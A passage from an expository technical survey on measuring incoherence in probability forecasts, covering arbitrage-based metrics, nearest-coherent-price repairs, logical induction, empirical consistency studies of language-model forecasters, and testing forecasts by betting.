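The theorem also limits how much incoherence rounding can produce. If a coherent model rounds its probabilities to four decimal places, no price moves by more than 0.00005, so the guaranteed profit can't exceed 0.00005 per share. Andrews and Sarkar use this limit to rule out rounding as the explanation for the profits they find. For a model that answers in whole percentages, the limit would be half a cent, which is almost half the profit in the stock example.

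Dragonevskiy (2026) gives the same proof in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* and credits the result to earlier work, including a 2015 paper in which De Bona and Finger showed that inconsistency measures based on Dutch books coincide with those based on distance. *Measuring Inconsistency in Probabilistic Knowledge Bases* (2012) had used the distance approach, which looks for the smallest changes that make a set of probabilities consistent.

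A different limit on the bets leads to a different distance. Kato gives each claim a weight $w_i$, with the weights adding up to 1, and lets the trader buy or sell up to $w_i$ shares of that claim. By the same argument, the guaranteed profit is then

$$\min_{\pi}\;\sum_i w_i\,\big|(M\pi)_i-p_i\big|,$$

an average gap instead of the largest one. Suppose a model prices 100 unrelated claims and their negations, and one pair adds up to \$1.10 while the other 99 add up to a dollar. With a limit on the total stake, the trader puts everything on the bad pair and earns 5 cents per share. It would earn the same if all 100 pairs added up to \$1.10. With equal weights, Kato's measure is 0.05 cents in the first case and 5 cents in the second. A tester who wants to know how often a model contradicts itself should therefore use separate limits, while the limit on the total stake is better for finding the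 single worst contradiction.

### Combining at most k claims

The linear program has one inequality for each world, and $m$ claims can have up to $2^m$ worlds. Dragonevskiy gets round this by limiting how many claims a trader may combine. If $S$ is a group of claims and $p_S$ is the list of their prices, the best guaranteed profit with at most $k$ claims is

$$G_k(p)=\max_{|S|\le k} G(p_S).$$

It equals the largest distance to coherence within any group of $k$ claims, and it can only grow with $k$, which gives a ladder of tests:

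$$G_1\le G_2\le\cdots\le G_m=G.$$

The ten digit claims at 12 cents each show how a list can pass the lower rungs. Any eight of them add up to 96 cents, which is coherent because the digit may be one of the other two, so a trader limited to eight claims has no guaranteed profit. A trader that sells nine claims collects \$1.08 and pays out at most \$1, so it earns at least 8 cents, or about 0.9 cents per share. If it sells all ten, it earns 2 cents per share.

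A model that prices everything at 50 cents is an even simpler case. Every claim and its negation add up to a dollar, so the model passes all tests on negation pairs. In fact it passes every test on two claims, as long as the stated relations don't already settle either of them. Now take two claims $A$ and $B$ that can't both be true, together with "$A$ or $B$". The trader sells a third of a share of each part and buys a third of a share of the combination. The payouts cancel in every world, and the trader keeps

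$$\frac{0.5+0.5-0.5}{3}=\frac16$$

of a dollar per unit staked. The nearest coherent prices are 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3, each of which is 1/6 away from 50 cents. Anyone who tests a model only on negations could mistake this complete lack of information for perfect coherence.

For fixed $k$, the work grows only polynomially with the number of claims. A list of 1,000 claims contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, and each triple has at most eight worlds. But there are about $2.6\times 10^{23}$ groups of ten, so in practice a tester can't raise $k$ far without selecting which groups to check. Dragonevskiy considers only groups that match a known rule of inference, such as a claim with its negation for $k=2$, or two claims with their conjunction for $k=3$, so the tester also knows each group's possible worlds in advance. Finding the possible worlds can be hard even for a single arbitrary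 claim, because a long formula may be a contradiction that nobody has noticed.

The full test of coherence is NP-complete. Take a set of conditions such as "$A$ or not $B$ or $C$" and price each at a dollar. These prices are coherent exactly when some world satisfies all the conditions, because a distribution that gives each condition probability 1 can't put weight on any other world. A fast test of coherence would therefore solve the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete and has no known fast general method. Any coherent list of $m$ prices is a weighted average of at most $m+1$ worlds, so someone who has these worlds and their weights can verify the prices quickly. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) studies the same problem under the name of probabilistic satisfiability.

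Dragonevskiy proposes the ladder as a definition of how well a model understands a vocabulary, and uses it to train models. The mathematics doesn't depend on that interpretation, so a tester can report $G_2$ and $G_3$ as partial measurements of coherence. A positive value at any rung proves that the full list is incoherent, but a value of zero doesn't rule out a positive value at a higher rung.

Limiting the number of claims also differs from the logical induction criterion's limit on computing time. A polynomial-time trader may combine hundreds of claims if it finds the right combination quickly, and it may exploit patterns that don't depend on relations within one small group of claims.

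### Moving prices to the nearest coherent list

If prices are incoherent, some other list of prices is more accurate whatever the truth turns out to be. The Brier score measures accuracy by the squared difference between each probability and the truth, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. Here we add the squares over all claims, so the score for a list of prices $p$ in a world $w$ is $\|p-w\|^2$, the squared straight-line distance between them.

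Let $c$ be the coherent list closest to $p$ in straight-line distance. For any possible world $w$,

$$\|p-w\|^2=\|p-c\|^2+\|c-w\|^2+2\,(p-c)\cdot(c-w).$$

The last term can't be negative. If it were, the direction from $c$ to $w$ would point partly towards $p$, and a small step in that direction would bring us closer to $p$. The step would end at a coherent list, because $w$ is itself coherent and any average of coherent lists is coherent. But $c$ was already the closest. Therefore

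$$\|c-w\|^2\;\le\;\|p-w\|^2-\|p-c\|^2,$$

and moving from $p$ to $c$ improves the score in every possible world by at least the squared distance moved.

The model that prices $A$, $B$ and "$A$ or $B$" at 50 cents each scores 0.75 in every world. At the nearest coherent prices, it would score 2/3 in every world. The improvement of 1/12 equals the squared distance between the two sets of prices, $3\times(1/6)^2$. In the stock example the improvement is only about 0.0004, because the distance is small and squaring makes it smaller still.

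The proof uses only the fact that the set of coherent lists is convex and contains every possible world. Dragonevskiy points out that, for any $k$, making a list coherent within all groups of $k$ claims therefore improves its score too, even if larger groups remain incoherent.

The improvement depends on how "nearest" is defined. The linear program minimises the largest gap, and several coherent lists may tie. Suppose the model also prices an unrelated claim $D$ at 50 cents. Since the other prices must move by 1/6 anyway, the program could move $D$ to 2/3 without increasing the largest gap. If $D$ is false, this raises the squared error by about 0.19, more than twice the reduction on the other three claims. A tester who wants the improvement should instead minimise the sum of the squared gaps.

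A coherent list cannot be corrected in this way. Its prices are the probabilities of some distribution over worlds, and every other list has a worse expected score under that distribution, so no other list can score better in every world. De Finetti used both the betting argument and the squared-error argument to define coherence. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane give conditions under which other scoring rules can replace squared error in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*.

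### Coherence and the criterion

A logical inductor doesn't have to be coherent on any particular day. On a day when all its prices are 0, "$\phi$ or not $\phi$" costs nothing and pays a dollar in every world, so the guaranteed profit is a dollar per share, the maximum. If the test covers the whole language, the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues gives the same result every day, because it always leaves infinitely many sentences of this form at a price of 0. It still satisfies the criterion, because no polynomial-time trader can keep finding these sentences forever. Guaranteed profit is therefore a useful measure only on a finite set of claims that the tester has chosen.

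Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price a logical inductor assigns to each sentence converges, and that the limiting prices are coherent, meaning that they form a probability distribution over the worlds consistent with the theory.

Coherence is not enough to meet the criterion either. Andrews and Sarkar mention a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. The forecast is absurd but coherent, because it describes a possible world. Similarly, a mathematical dogmatist might be certain that a distant digit of pi is a 3. The table compares this dogmatist's prices for the ten claims about that digit with three other price lists, assuming each digit is equally likely.

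| Prices for the ten claims | Guaranteed profit per share | Average Brier score, summed over the claims |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cents each | 0 | 0.900 |
| 12 cents each | 2 cents | 0.904 |
| \$1 for "it is a 3", 0 for the rest | 0 | 1.800 |
| 50 cents each | 40 cents | 2.500 |

The dogmatist does better than the 12-cent list on guaranteed profit, but its Brier score is about twice as high. If the dogmatist makes the same mistake about a new digit each day, a trader can take a free share of "it is a 7" every time. The trader risks nothing and gains a dollar whenever the digit is a 7, so it exploits the market if infinitely many 7s come up. A trader that must profit in every possible world never makes this trade, because the stated relations allow the digit to be a 3.

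A model can also have either coherence or calibration without the other. In essence, Kato describes a model that correctly prices 1,000 claims, half of them true, at 0 or a dollar, but prices every negation at 50 cents. It is perfectly calibrated, since all the claims it prices at a dollar are true, none of those at 0 are, and half of those at 50 cents are. But the prices of each claim and its negation add up to either 50 cents or \$1.50, so a trader can buy or sell both for a guaranteed profit of 25 cents per share.

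Calibration requires coherence on average. If a calibrated model prices many claims and their negations, the average price of the claims must match the fraction of them that are true, and the same holds for the negations. These two fractions add up to 1. So if the average prices add up to 1.1, the model is miscalibrated on at least one of the two groups, and we can tell this without knowing which claims are true.

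### When a contradiction amounts to exploitation

A trader can make a sure profit from a single list of contradictory prices only once, but exploitation requires unlimited profit. Whether a contradiction leads to exploitation depends on whether it recurs and on when the deductive process proves the logical relation that the prices violate.

Suppose first that the claims stay the same, that the process has proved by day $N$ that $A$ and $B$ exclude each other, and that "$A$ or $B$" costs at least a cent more than $A$ and $B$ together every day. From day $N$ on, a trader can sell "$A$ or $B$" and buy $A$ and $B$ each day. It earns at least a cent a day in every open world, so its profit grows without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues use this trader to prove that the limiting prices are coherent. If the excess appears only on some days, the trader can make its order proportional to the excess,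 which keeps the order continuous in the prices. It still exploits the market if the excess is at least a cent on infinitely many days.

A trader can make unlimited profit even from a contradiction that shrinks over time. After day $N$ the trade carries no risk, so nothing limits its size. If the excess is $1/n^2$ dollars on day $n$, the trader can trade $n^2$ shares of each claim and earn a dollar every day.

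The trader has to be more careful if the claims change daily and their relations are still unproved. For example, the slow program described earlier always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and on day $n$ the market prices the three possible outputs for input $n$. If the three prices add up to less than 95 cents infinitely often, a trader that buys all three every time may accumulate unlimited possible losses, because the deductive process may take a long time to rule out worlds in which none of the three is right. The trader can instead hold one set at a time, like the trader behind provability induction, and wait to buy the next until the current set is worth a dollar in every world not yet ruled out. It then earns at least 5 cents on each set.

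Garrabrant and colleagues conclude that the sum of the three prices in a logical inductor must tend to 1. The same holds for any linear relation among a bounded number of shares, if a polynomial-time program can write down the claims. But a shrinking contradiction may be harmless here. If the shortfall on day $n$ is $1/n^2$ dollars and the proofs come later, the trader's gains stay bounded even if it reinvests them all, because its budget limits how many sets it can hold.

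Some contradictions don't appear in any single list of probabilities. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) considers a forecaster whose current probabilities differ from the average it expects for its later ones. Someone can offer this forecaster a sequence of contracts, each fair by its probabilities at the time, that together guarantee it a loss. If $D$ is the distance between the two forecasts, which for a single yes-or-no claim is the difference between the two probabilities, the largest sure loss is a fraction $D/(1+D)$ of the forecaster's initial wealth. A model that prices a claim at 30 cents while its prices imply an average of 60 cents next week could lose 23% of its wealth this way, even if its list is coherent on both days.

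## Arbitrage measured in language models

Researchers can test for guaranteed profit without knowing the right answers, so they can also apply the test to questions that nobody can answer for years. Early work such as Zhu and Griffiths's *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) found that language models often break the rules of probability, with errors that resemble people's. Later studies calculated what a trader could earn from such errors, mostly on questions about future events.

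### Ten checks on forecasting questions

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) starts from yes-or-no questions whose answers were already known. The forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold supplied 242 of them, and a language model wrote another 1,000 from news articles. All the events happened in the spring and summer of 2024, after the tested models' training data ended.

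GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then turned these questions into groups with a known logical relation. From $P$ and $Q$, for example, it wrote "$P$ and $Q$" and "$P$ or $Q$". Random pairing would have combined unrelated questions, such as the value of SpaceX given a good rice harvest in Sri Lanka, so a model scored 2,000 combinations for relevance and the researchers kept the best 200 for each check. Another model call rejected groups without the intended relation, such as those where the "negation" wasn't the exact opposite of the original. Any faulty group that got through would count against the forecaster, even if the forecaster's prices were sensible.

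The researchers put each question to the forecaster separately and checked the answers against ten consistency conditions. In the table, $p$ is the forecaster's price. The failure rates are for OpenAI's o1-mini on the questions from forecasting sites. The last two columns give the correlation, across forecasters, between the size of the violations and the Brier score. A positive number means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

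| Check | Condition | Failure rate of o1-mini | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | $p(P)+p(\text{not }P)=1$ | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | $p(P)=p(Q)$ if $P$ and $Q$ are equivalent | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | $p(P)\le p(Q)$ if $P$ implies $Q$ | 27% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | $p(P)+p(Q)=p(P\text{ or }Q)+p(P\text{ and }Q)$ | 65% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
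| And | $p(P\text{ and }Q)$ lies between $\max(p(P)+p(Q)-1,\,0)$ and $\min(p(P),\,p(Q))$ | 24% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | $p(P\text{ or }Q)$ lies between $\max(p(P),\,p(Q))$ and $\min(1,\,p(P)+p(Q))$ | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | $p(P\text{ or }Q)=p(P)+p(Q\text{ and not }P)$ | 60% | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | $p(P)\,p(Q\text{ given }P)=p(P\text{ and }Q)$ | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | $p(P)\,p(Q\text{ given }P)\,p(R\text{ given }P\text{ and }Q)=p(P\text{ and }Q\text{ and }R)$ | 30% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
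| Expected evidence | $p(P)=p(P\text{ given }Q)\,p(Q)+p(P\text{ given not }Q)\,(1-p(Q))$ | 47% | 0.20 | −0.11 |

These failure rates and correlations use the *arbitrage metric*, the largest profit that a trader can guarantee by moving a market maker's prices. The market maker starts at the forecaster's prices and charges more for each further share, instead of selling any number of shares at a fixed price. Moving the price of a claim from $q$ to $q'$ gains the trader $\ln(q'/q)$ dollars if the claim is true and $\ln\frac{1-q'}{1-q}$ if it is false.

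Suppose the forecaster prices a claim at $a$ and its negation at $b$, and the trader moves these prices to $r$ and $1-r$. Its profit is

$$2\ln r-\ln\big(a(1-b)\big)\ \text{ if the claim is true,}\qquad 2\ln(1-r)-\ln\big((1-a)\,b\big)\ \text{ if it is false.}$$

Raising $r$ increases the first profit and reduces the second, so the best guarantee comes from the $r$ that makes them equal. That gives

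$$-2\ln\Big(\sqrt{a(1-b)}+\sqrt{(1-a)\,b}\Big).$$

When a claim and its negation are priced at 0.5 and 0.6, the guaranteed profit is about one cent, and Paleka and colleagues count any group that reaches this level as a failure. On the measure that divides by shares, a trader earns 5 cents per share from this pair. The trader earns the same from a claim priced at 0.89 and its negation at 0.01, because both pairs sum to 10 cents away from a dollar, but the arbitrage metric for the second pair is 5.7 cents instead of about one. A gap between 1% and 11% is therefore a much larger violation on the arbitrage metric than a gap between 50% and 60%.

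A second measure, the *frequentist metric*, compares the real forecaster with an imaginary one that simulates the future many times and reports how often each event occurs. The imaginary forecaster would violate the conditions slightly by chance. The metric divides the real forecaster's violation by the standard deviation of this chance error, and is scaled so that the number of simulations doesn't matter.

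The study covered eight models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and used 500 groups per check for all except the expensive o1-preview. At the time, o1-mini was among the best reasoning models, yet it gave the two versions noticeably different probabilities in more than half of the paraphrased pairs. It did better on the "consequence" and "and" checks, perhaps because these conditions are inequalities, which leave more room for error, but it still failed nearly half of the "or" groups.

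### Fifteen models and a day's stock return

Andrews and Sarkar chose events for which the related questions can be written without a language model. They drew 100 stock-days, two stocks on each of 50 dates between August and December 2025. For each one, they gave the model the stock's previous 60 daily returns, divided by their standard deviation, and asked it to forecast the next day's return on the same scale. The return could fall into one of four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, or above 1. These ranges combine into $2^4-2=14$ events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. They asked each question in a new session without naming the company, and the model answered to four decimal places.

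The linear program described earlier then found the best sure bet across all 14 prices. This test is stricter than checking one condition at a time because it catches every contradiction among the prices.

The study collected 365,100 answers, 345,500 of them from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released ten days before the sample began. The researchers used this model for most of their experiments because it had seemed unusually coherent in early trials on other data. The other 14 models answered each of the 14 questions once per stock-day.

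A trader could guarantee an average profit of 0.0021 per unit staked against GPT-OSS-120B (95% confidence interval 0.0015 to 0.0027), or about a fifth of a cent per share. The profit was at least a tenth of a cent on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least a full cent on 6, far more than rounding could explain.

Every other model did worse, including much newer systems such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, run at their providers' default reasoning settings. The highest average profit was 0.199, against Mistral Small 3.2. This is not far below the profit available against a model with no information that priced all 14 events at 50 cents. Such a model would value the four single ranges at \$2 in total, and a trader would keep 25 cents by selling it a quarter of a share of each.

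Accuracy varied far less, with Brier scores, averaged over events, all between 0.197 and 0.216. Daily returns are hard to predict, which leaves little room for skill. If the scaled returns followed a standard bell curve, a forecaster who knew only this would expect a score of about 0.205, while one who always answered 50% would score 0.25.

The range is also narrow because small profits become much smaller when squared. Whatever happens, moving prices to the nearest coherent list lowers the total squared error by at least the square of the guaranteed profit. This guarantees an improvement of about $0.199^2/14\approx 0.003$ per event for Mistral Small 3.2, and less than a millionth for GPT-OSS-120B. Two models' profits can therefore differ a hundredfold while their Brier scores differ very little.

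The guaranteed profit is much more sensitive than the Brier score to differences between models. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between two models excludes zero for 101 of the 105 pairs in guaranteed profit, but for only 32 in Brier score.

Because the test doesn't need outcomes, the researchers could also ask about a single trading day two, five or ten years after the original date. The average profit for those days was between 0.7 and 0.8 cents per share, more than three times the profit for the next day. Paleka and colleagues built a larger set of such questions, with 3,000 groups that resolve in 2028.

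### More events, more profit

The guaranteed profit depends on both the model and the list of events. Adding an event to the list can't lower the profit, because the trader can ignore the new event.

Andrews and Sarkar showed GPT-OSS-120B the past returns of two stocks and asked for the probabilities of the 14 events for each. The two stocks' returns are logically unrelated, so the arbitrage profit on both lists of events together is the larger of the two separate profits. They then added 16 joint events, such as "stock A falls in the lowest range and stock B in the highest". The average profit rose by 0.0024 per unit staked, which is more than the total profit in the original experiment.

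The number of events alone could cause part of such a rise, so the researchers also compared lists of equal length. Each list had the four ranges for stock A and four joint events. In a "linked" list, the joint events cover every outcome for stock B within one range of stock A, so their prices must add up to the price of that range. In a "dispersed" list, each joint event belongs to a different range, and the prices only have to satisfy inequalities. The profit was 0.0010 higher on the linked lists, and 0.0021 higher in a similar experiment with one stock on two days. The model's prices for the parts and the whole didn't add up, and only the linked lists let a trader exploit that. The difference doesn't mean that the model reasoned worse about linked events, because it had answered every question in a separate session.

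Scores from different studies can't be compared directly. A failed negation pair in the study by Paleka and colleagues can be worth 5 cents per share, about 24 times the average profit against GPT-OSS-120B. The earlier questions were about politics, sport and business, while the stock prompts supplied 60 numbers from which a model could work out reasonable frequencies, so the difference doesn't measure progress between 2024 and 2026.

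### The same events, asked differently

When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions into one prompt, the incoherence of GPT-OSS-120B fell to about the size of rounding error. Asking about an event together with its complement also reduced the arbitrage profit, while pairing more weakly related events increased it.

The model can evidently give 14 consistent probabilities when it sees the whole list. When the questions are asked separately, its answers don't reliably reflect the same underlying distribution. Random variation explains little of this, since 95% of its answers were identical in all five runs of the same prompt, and averaging the five runs reduced the profit only modestly.

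Telling the model how many of the 60 past returns fell in each range made its prices more coherent. Its prices became much less coherent when it was told to count those returns itself, start from the resulting proportions and then apply its judgment, even though correct counts would have given it coherent starting estimates. Naming the company raised the arbitrage profit slightly, and adding a news headline raised it a lot.

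The researchers also added one of seven short notes from the person requesting the forecast. Most of the notes raised the profit by a statistically significant amount, including "I had coffee this morning, by the way." The largest increases, up to about tenfold, came from an expression of optimism and from an uninformed guess that the probability was around 70%. Optimism about a stock shouldn't make the prices contradict each other, even if it arguably carries some information.

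A small shift can produce an effect this large. Suppose a model starts with coherent prices, and the guess pulls every answer one-twentieth of the way towards 70%. An event priced at 25 cents moves by only about 2 cents, but the four single ranges now cost \$1.09 together. A trader that sells a quarter of a share of each therefore keeps 2.25 cents, about eleven times the original profit. It is unknown whether the notes work this way, because the study reports their effect on profit without breaking it down.

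*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) found that question order strongly affected the probabilities models reported after seeing evidence. In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), the proposal behind the stock experiments, Andrews recommends giving the model one fixed role, such as weather forecaster, for the whole batch of questions. It isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree.

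The method of eliciting confidence can change the result even more. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) tested Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking on two-step factual questions, such as where the director of a certain film was born. The model should be at least as confident when it is told the director's name and asked only for the birthplace, because a correct answer to the full question is also correct for this easier one. The model broke this rule on 4.9% of questions when it stated its confidence in words, and on 31% when the researchers measured confidence by how many of 16 runs gave the same answer.

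The stated confidences looked better only because nearly all were close to 100%, and two equal numbers can't violate an inequality. They failed another test badly. For open-ended questions with one correct answer, the researchers added up the model's stated confidence in each different answer it had produced. The total should be 1, but it differed from 1 by 5.06 on average. A trader could sell a bet on each of these answers for about \$6 in total and pay out at most \$1. Confidence measured by agreement between runs passes this test automatically, because the shares of the 16 runs that gave each answer always add up to 1.

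Some of the violations in the 31% may be noise, because a frequency estimated from 16 runs can have a standard error of up to 12.5 percentage points. Matta and colleagues argue against this explanation on the grounds that using 16 runs instead of 4 increased the differences between paraphrased prompts. That evidence concerns paraphrases, so it doesn't directly settle how many of the errors on two-step questions are due to chance. (The same researchers also present their tests as a benchmark, CoherenceBench, in *Rethinking LLM Confidence*.)

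Reasoning before answering helps with some of these problems. The models in *From Prompts to Posteriors* couldn't keep their probabilities consistent without it. In tests by Matta and colleagues, prompting Llama-3-8B to think step by step reduced its product-rule error from 0.244 to 0.144 but barely changed its sensitivity to paraphrasing.

A model also won't necessarily trade at a price equal to its stated probability. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025) found that models in a simulated prediction market often bet against predictions in which they had expressed high confidence.

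### Coherence and accuracy

In the stock experiments, models with more coherent prices were generally more accurate. The rank correlation between coherence and accuracy was 0.91, where 1 would mean that both measures put the models in the same order. Some of the 15 models may have seen the actual returns during training, which could have improved their Brier scores. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2026) describes many ways for information about the outcome to leak into such tests.

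In the earlier study by Paleka and colleagues, overall arbitrage violations had a correlation with the Brier score of 0.62 on the forecasting-site questions and 0.49 on the news questions. For the frequentist metric, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.66. By comparison, each model's error rate on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, had correlations with the Brier score of 0.55 and 0.38. Consistency thus seems to be a somewhat better indicator of forecasting skill than a general test of knowledge, although the study included few forecasters and excluded those that did worse than always answering 50%.

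The correlations vary widely between checks, plausibly because a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes seven of the ten. It fails only "but" and the two conditional checks because, for example, $0.5\times 0.5$ isn't 0.5. On the news questions, these three checks have the highest correlations in the table. On the forecasting-site questions, the two conditional checks again have the highest correlations, while "but" is near the bottom. Negation, the easiest check to explain and run, has a negative correlation on the news questions.

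Larger models also tend to update more consistently. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found a correlation of 0.906 between the logarithm of a model's size and a coefficient that measures agreement with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. But Dragonevskiy warns that models can look more coherent as they grow partly because they become nearly certain of everything, which a measure of guaranteed profit can't distinguish from real improvement.

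Better models could be both more coherent and more accurate even if making a model's answers coherent doesn't make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested whether it does with a program called ArbitrageForecaster. It takes a question, generates related ones, and asks an ordinary forecaster for a price on each. It then computes the coherent prices a trader would choose to make the largest guaranteed profit, and returns the new price of the original question. For a claim priced at 0.5 with its negation at 0.6, it returns about 0.45.

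The program's output can still be incoherent across questions. Suppose the forecaster prices a claim at 0.5, a paraphrase at 0.6 and a paraphrase of that paraphrase at 0.7. The program averages the first two prices for the claim and the last two for the first paraphrase, returning about 0.55 and 0.65, which still disagree. Running the program on its own output narrows the gap further, but for checks on pairs of questions, each round doubles the number of model calls. With GPT-4o-mini and up to four rounds, the program reduced violations of the checks it used, especially negation, but didn't reliably improve accuracy or results on other checks.

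Moving to the nearest coherent list provably improves the total Brier score over all the prices in the list, in every possible world. It can still worsen the score on the original question, the only one on which people judge the forecaster. In the example, both prices fall by 0.05. If the claim is true, the squared error on the claim, which is the original question, rises from 0.25 to 0.3025. The error on its negation falls from 0.36 to 0.3025, so the total error falls by 0.005.

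Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, compared several repairs on a forecaster built from GPT-5.1 and a news search. They used 1,587 questions from the ForecastBench benchmark, all from after May 10, 2026. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 generated a complement, a set of mutually exclusive alternatives and a chain of events in which each implies the next. Each percentage below is a change relative to the original forecasts, and a negative number is an improvement.

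| Repair | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of complements and alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Moving to the nearest consistent prices | −2.8% | −100% |
| Using a language model without further training | +4.0% | −100% |
| Averaging ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Using a model trained to reconcile the forecasts and their reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |

The second repair removed every violation but made the forecasts less accurate. The trained model did much better because it could read the reasoning behind each forecast. Without that text, its improvement fell from 9.3% to 2.7%, about the same as that of the purely mathematical repair. When two forecasts contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but the contradiction alone doesn't show which. The reasoning may show that one forecast took account of evidence that was missing from the other.

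When a model's answers are inconsistent, it's sometimes possible to know in advance which to trust. *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* found that language models widely violate the law of total probability, which requires the estimates for subgroups, weighted by size, to add up to the estimate for the whole population. Combining the subgroup estimates gave a more accurate answer than asking about the whole population directly.

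Improving accuracy can also increase coherence, though not on every check. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained the small model Qwen3-8B to forecast and then ran the ten consistency checks. Arbitrage violations fell by 15% overall and by 75% on the "and" check, but results on the negation check got worse.

*LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) also gives evidence against treating coherence as a goal in itself. It compares several ways for a model to update its probabilities. Some came close to applying Bayes' rule to the model's own beliefs, while others seemed to follow a learned heuristic, which often led to better results on the task. The researchers conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong, and exact reasoning from a wrong picture can do worse than a good heuristic.

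### Obvious relations and unproved facts

The uncertainty in these experiments is empirical, since no amount of computation today can reveal tomorrow's stock return. But the logical relations between the events are easy to verify, and a spreadsheet that stored one probability for each of the four ranges would satisfy all of them. The tests therefore measure whether a model's answers to separate questions are consistent with obvious logical relations.

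This has some bearing on logical uncertainty, because a reasoner with limited computing power may fail to notice what its own answers imply. If a model assigns probabilities to "from −1 to 0" and "from 0 to 1" in two sessions, those answers determine the probability it should assign to "from −1 to 1". To give a matching answer in a third session, it would have to repeat or remember the earlier work. But the near-perfect result with all 14 questions in one prompt suggests that the model has no difficulty with the logic itself.

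Claims about proof need a different set of relations. In *Coherence Under Commitment*, Mohammad and Hasan (2026) study whether a model affirms both that some premises imply $\phi$ and that they imply "not $\phi$". They measure the violation as the amount by which the two probabilities sum to more than 1. A model that never commits to either claim gets a perfect score, which they warn can mislead evaluators. A trader can't safely exploit this lack of commitment by buying both claims, because the premises may settle neither, leaving both shares worthless. Buying a claim and its ordinary negation would be safe, because one of the two must be true.

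A list of prices from a single time also can't test for no expected net update, the condition that rules out foreseeable drift. *From Drift to Coherence* comes closer to testing it by having a model answer the same multiple-choice question many times in sequence. Early in the sequence, the model's probabilities drifted in a way that violates this condition, although it had received no new outside evidence.

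None of these tests requires a model to anticipate a fact it hasn't been given. The slow program discussed earlier, for example, always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but a tester who doesn't know this can tell the trader only that the program gives at most one output for each input. A model that prices each of the three outputs at 1 cent is then coherent, because some other output remains possible. A logical inductor's three prices would eventually add up to nearly a dollar. To detect that the model hasn't learned the pattern, a trader has to buy the three claims without a guaranteed profit and wait for the answer.

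## Traders who bet on outcomes

A trader that bets without a guaranteed profit can lose money, and one that ends up ahead may only have been lucky. The tester therefore has to decide how much profit counts as evidence against the prices.

### Testing by betting

Statisticians have a method for this, in which a trader starts with \$1, bets on one claim at a time and never goes into debt. Let $p_i$ be the price of claim $i$, and let $\theta_i$ be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If the trader buys $\lambda_i$ shares per dollar of its current wealth (a negative number means a sale), its wealth after $n$ claims is

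$$K_n=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1+\lambda_i(\theta_i-p_i)\big).$$

The trader may base $\lambda_i$ on everything that happened earlier, but not on $\theta_i$. *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (2026) gives the limits that keep the trader out of debt. For each dollar it has, the trader may buy at most $1/p_i$ shares, which takes all its money, or sell at most $1/(1-p_i)$.

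If each price is the true probability of its claim, given everything that has happened so far, every bet is fair and the trader's expected wealth stays at \$1. By Ville's inequality, the probability that its wealth ever reaches \$20 is then at most 1/20, whatever its betting strategy. To prove this, suppose the trader stops betting once it has at least \$20. Its expected wealth after $n$ claims is still \$1. If $q$ is the probability that it has reached \$20 by then, its expected wealth is at least $20q$ dollars, because its wealth is never negative. So $q$ is at most 1/20 for every $n$.

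The French mathematician Jean Ville published this result in 1939. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), he called it the theorem of gamblers' ruin, because a gambler with one dollar has little chance of winning a casino's entire capital. Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk later built a theory of probability on betting games of this kind, and *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) describes Ville's result as one of its building blocks.

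A tester can use the inequality as an ordinary significance test. *Bits per Spike as a Betting Game* (2026), which applies it to predictions of brain activity, rejects a hypothesis at the usual 5% level once the bettor's wealth exceeds 20 times its starting value. The test is convenient for claims whose answers arrive one by one, because the inequality limits the chance that the wealth ever gets that high. A tester can therefore check the wealth every day and stop once it passes the threshold, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. In a conventional test, checking every day and stopping at the first significant result produces false alarms much more than 5% of the time.

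### How many claims it takes

Suppose a model prices a group of claims at 10 cents each and 15% of them turn out to be true. A trader that knows this rate and follows the Kelly rule multiplies its wealth by $0.15/0.10=1.5$ after each true claim and by $0.85/0.90\approx 0.944$ after each false one. It does so by spending 5.6 cents of every dollar it has on each claim. The logarithm of its wealth grows on average by

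$$g=0.15\ln 1.5+0.85\ln\frac{0.85}{0.90}\approx 0.0122$$

per claim. Since $\ln 20\approx 3.00$, a factor of 20 takes about 245 claims.

That figure is an average. To have \$20 after 245 claims, the trader needs 37 of them to be true, which happens only about half the time if the claims are independent. For a 90% chance of reaching \$20, the trader needs roughly 500 claims. A conventional test with a fixed number of claims would need about 360, so being able to stop at any time requires about 140 more.

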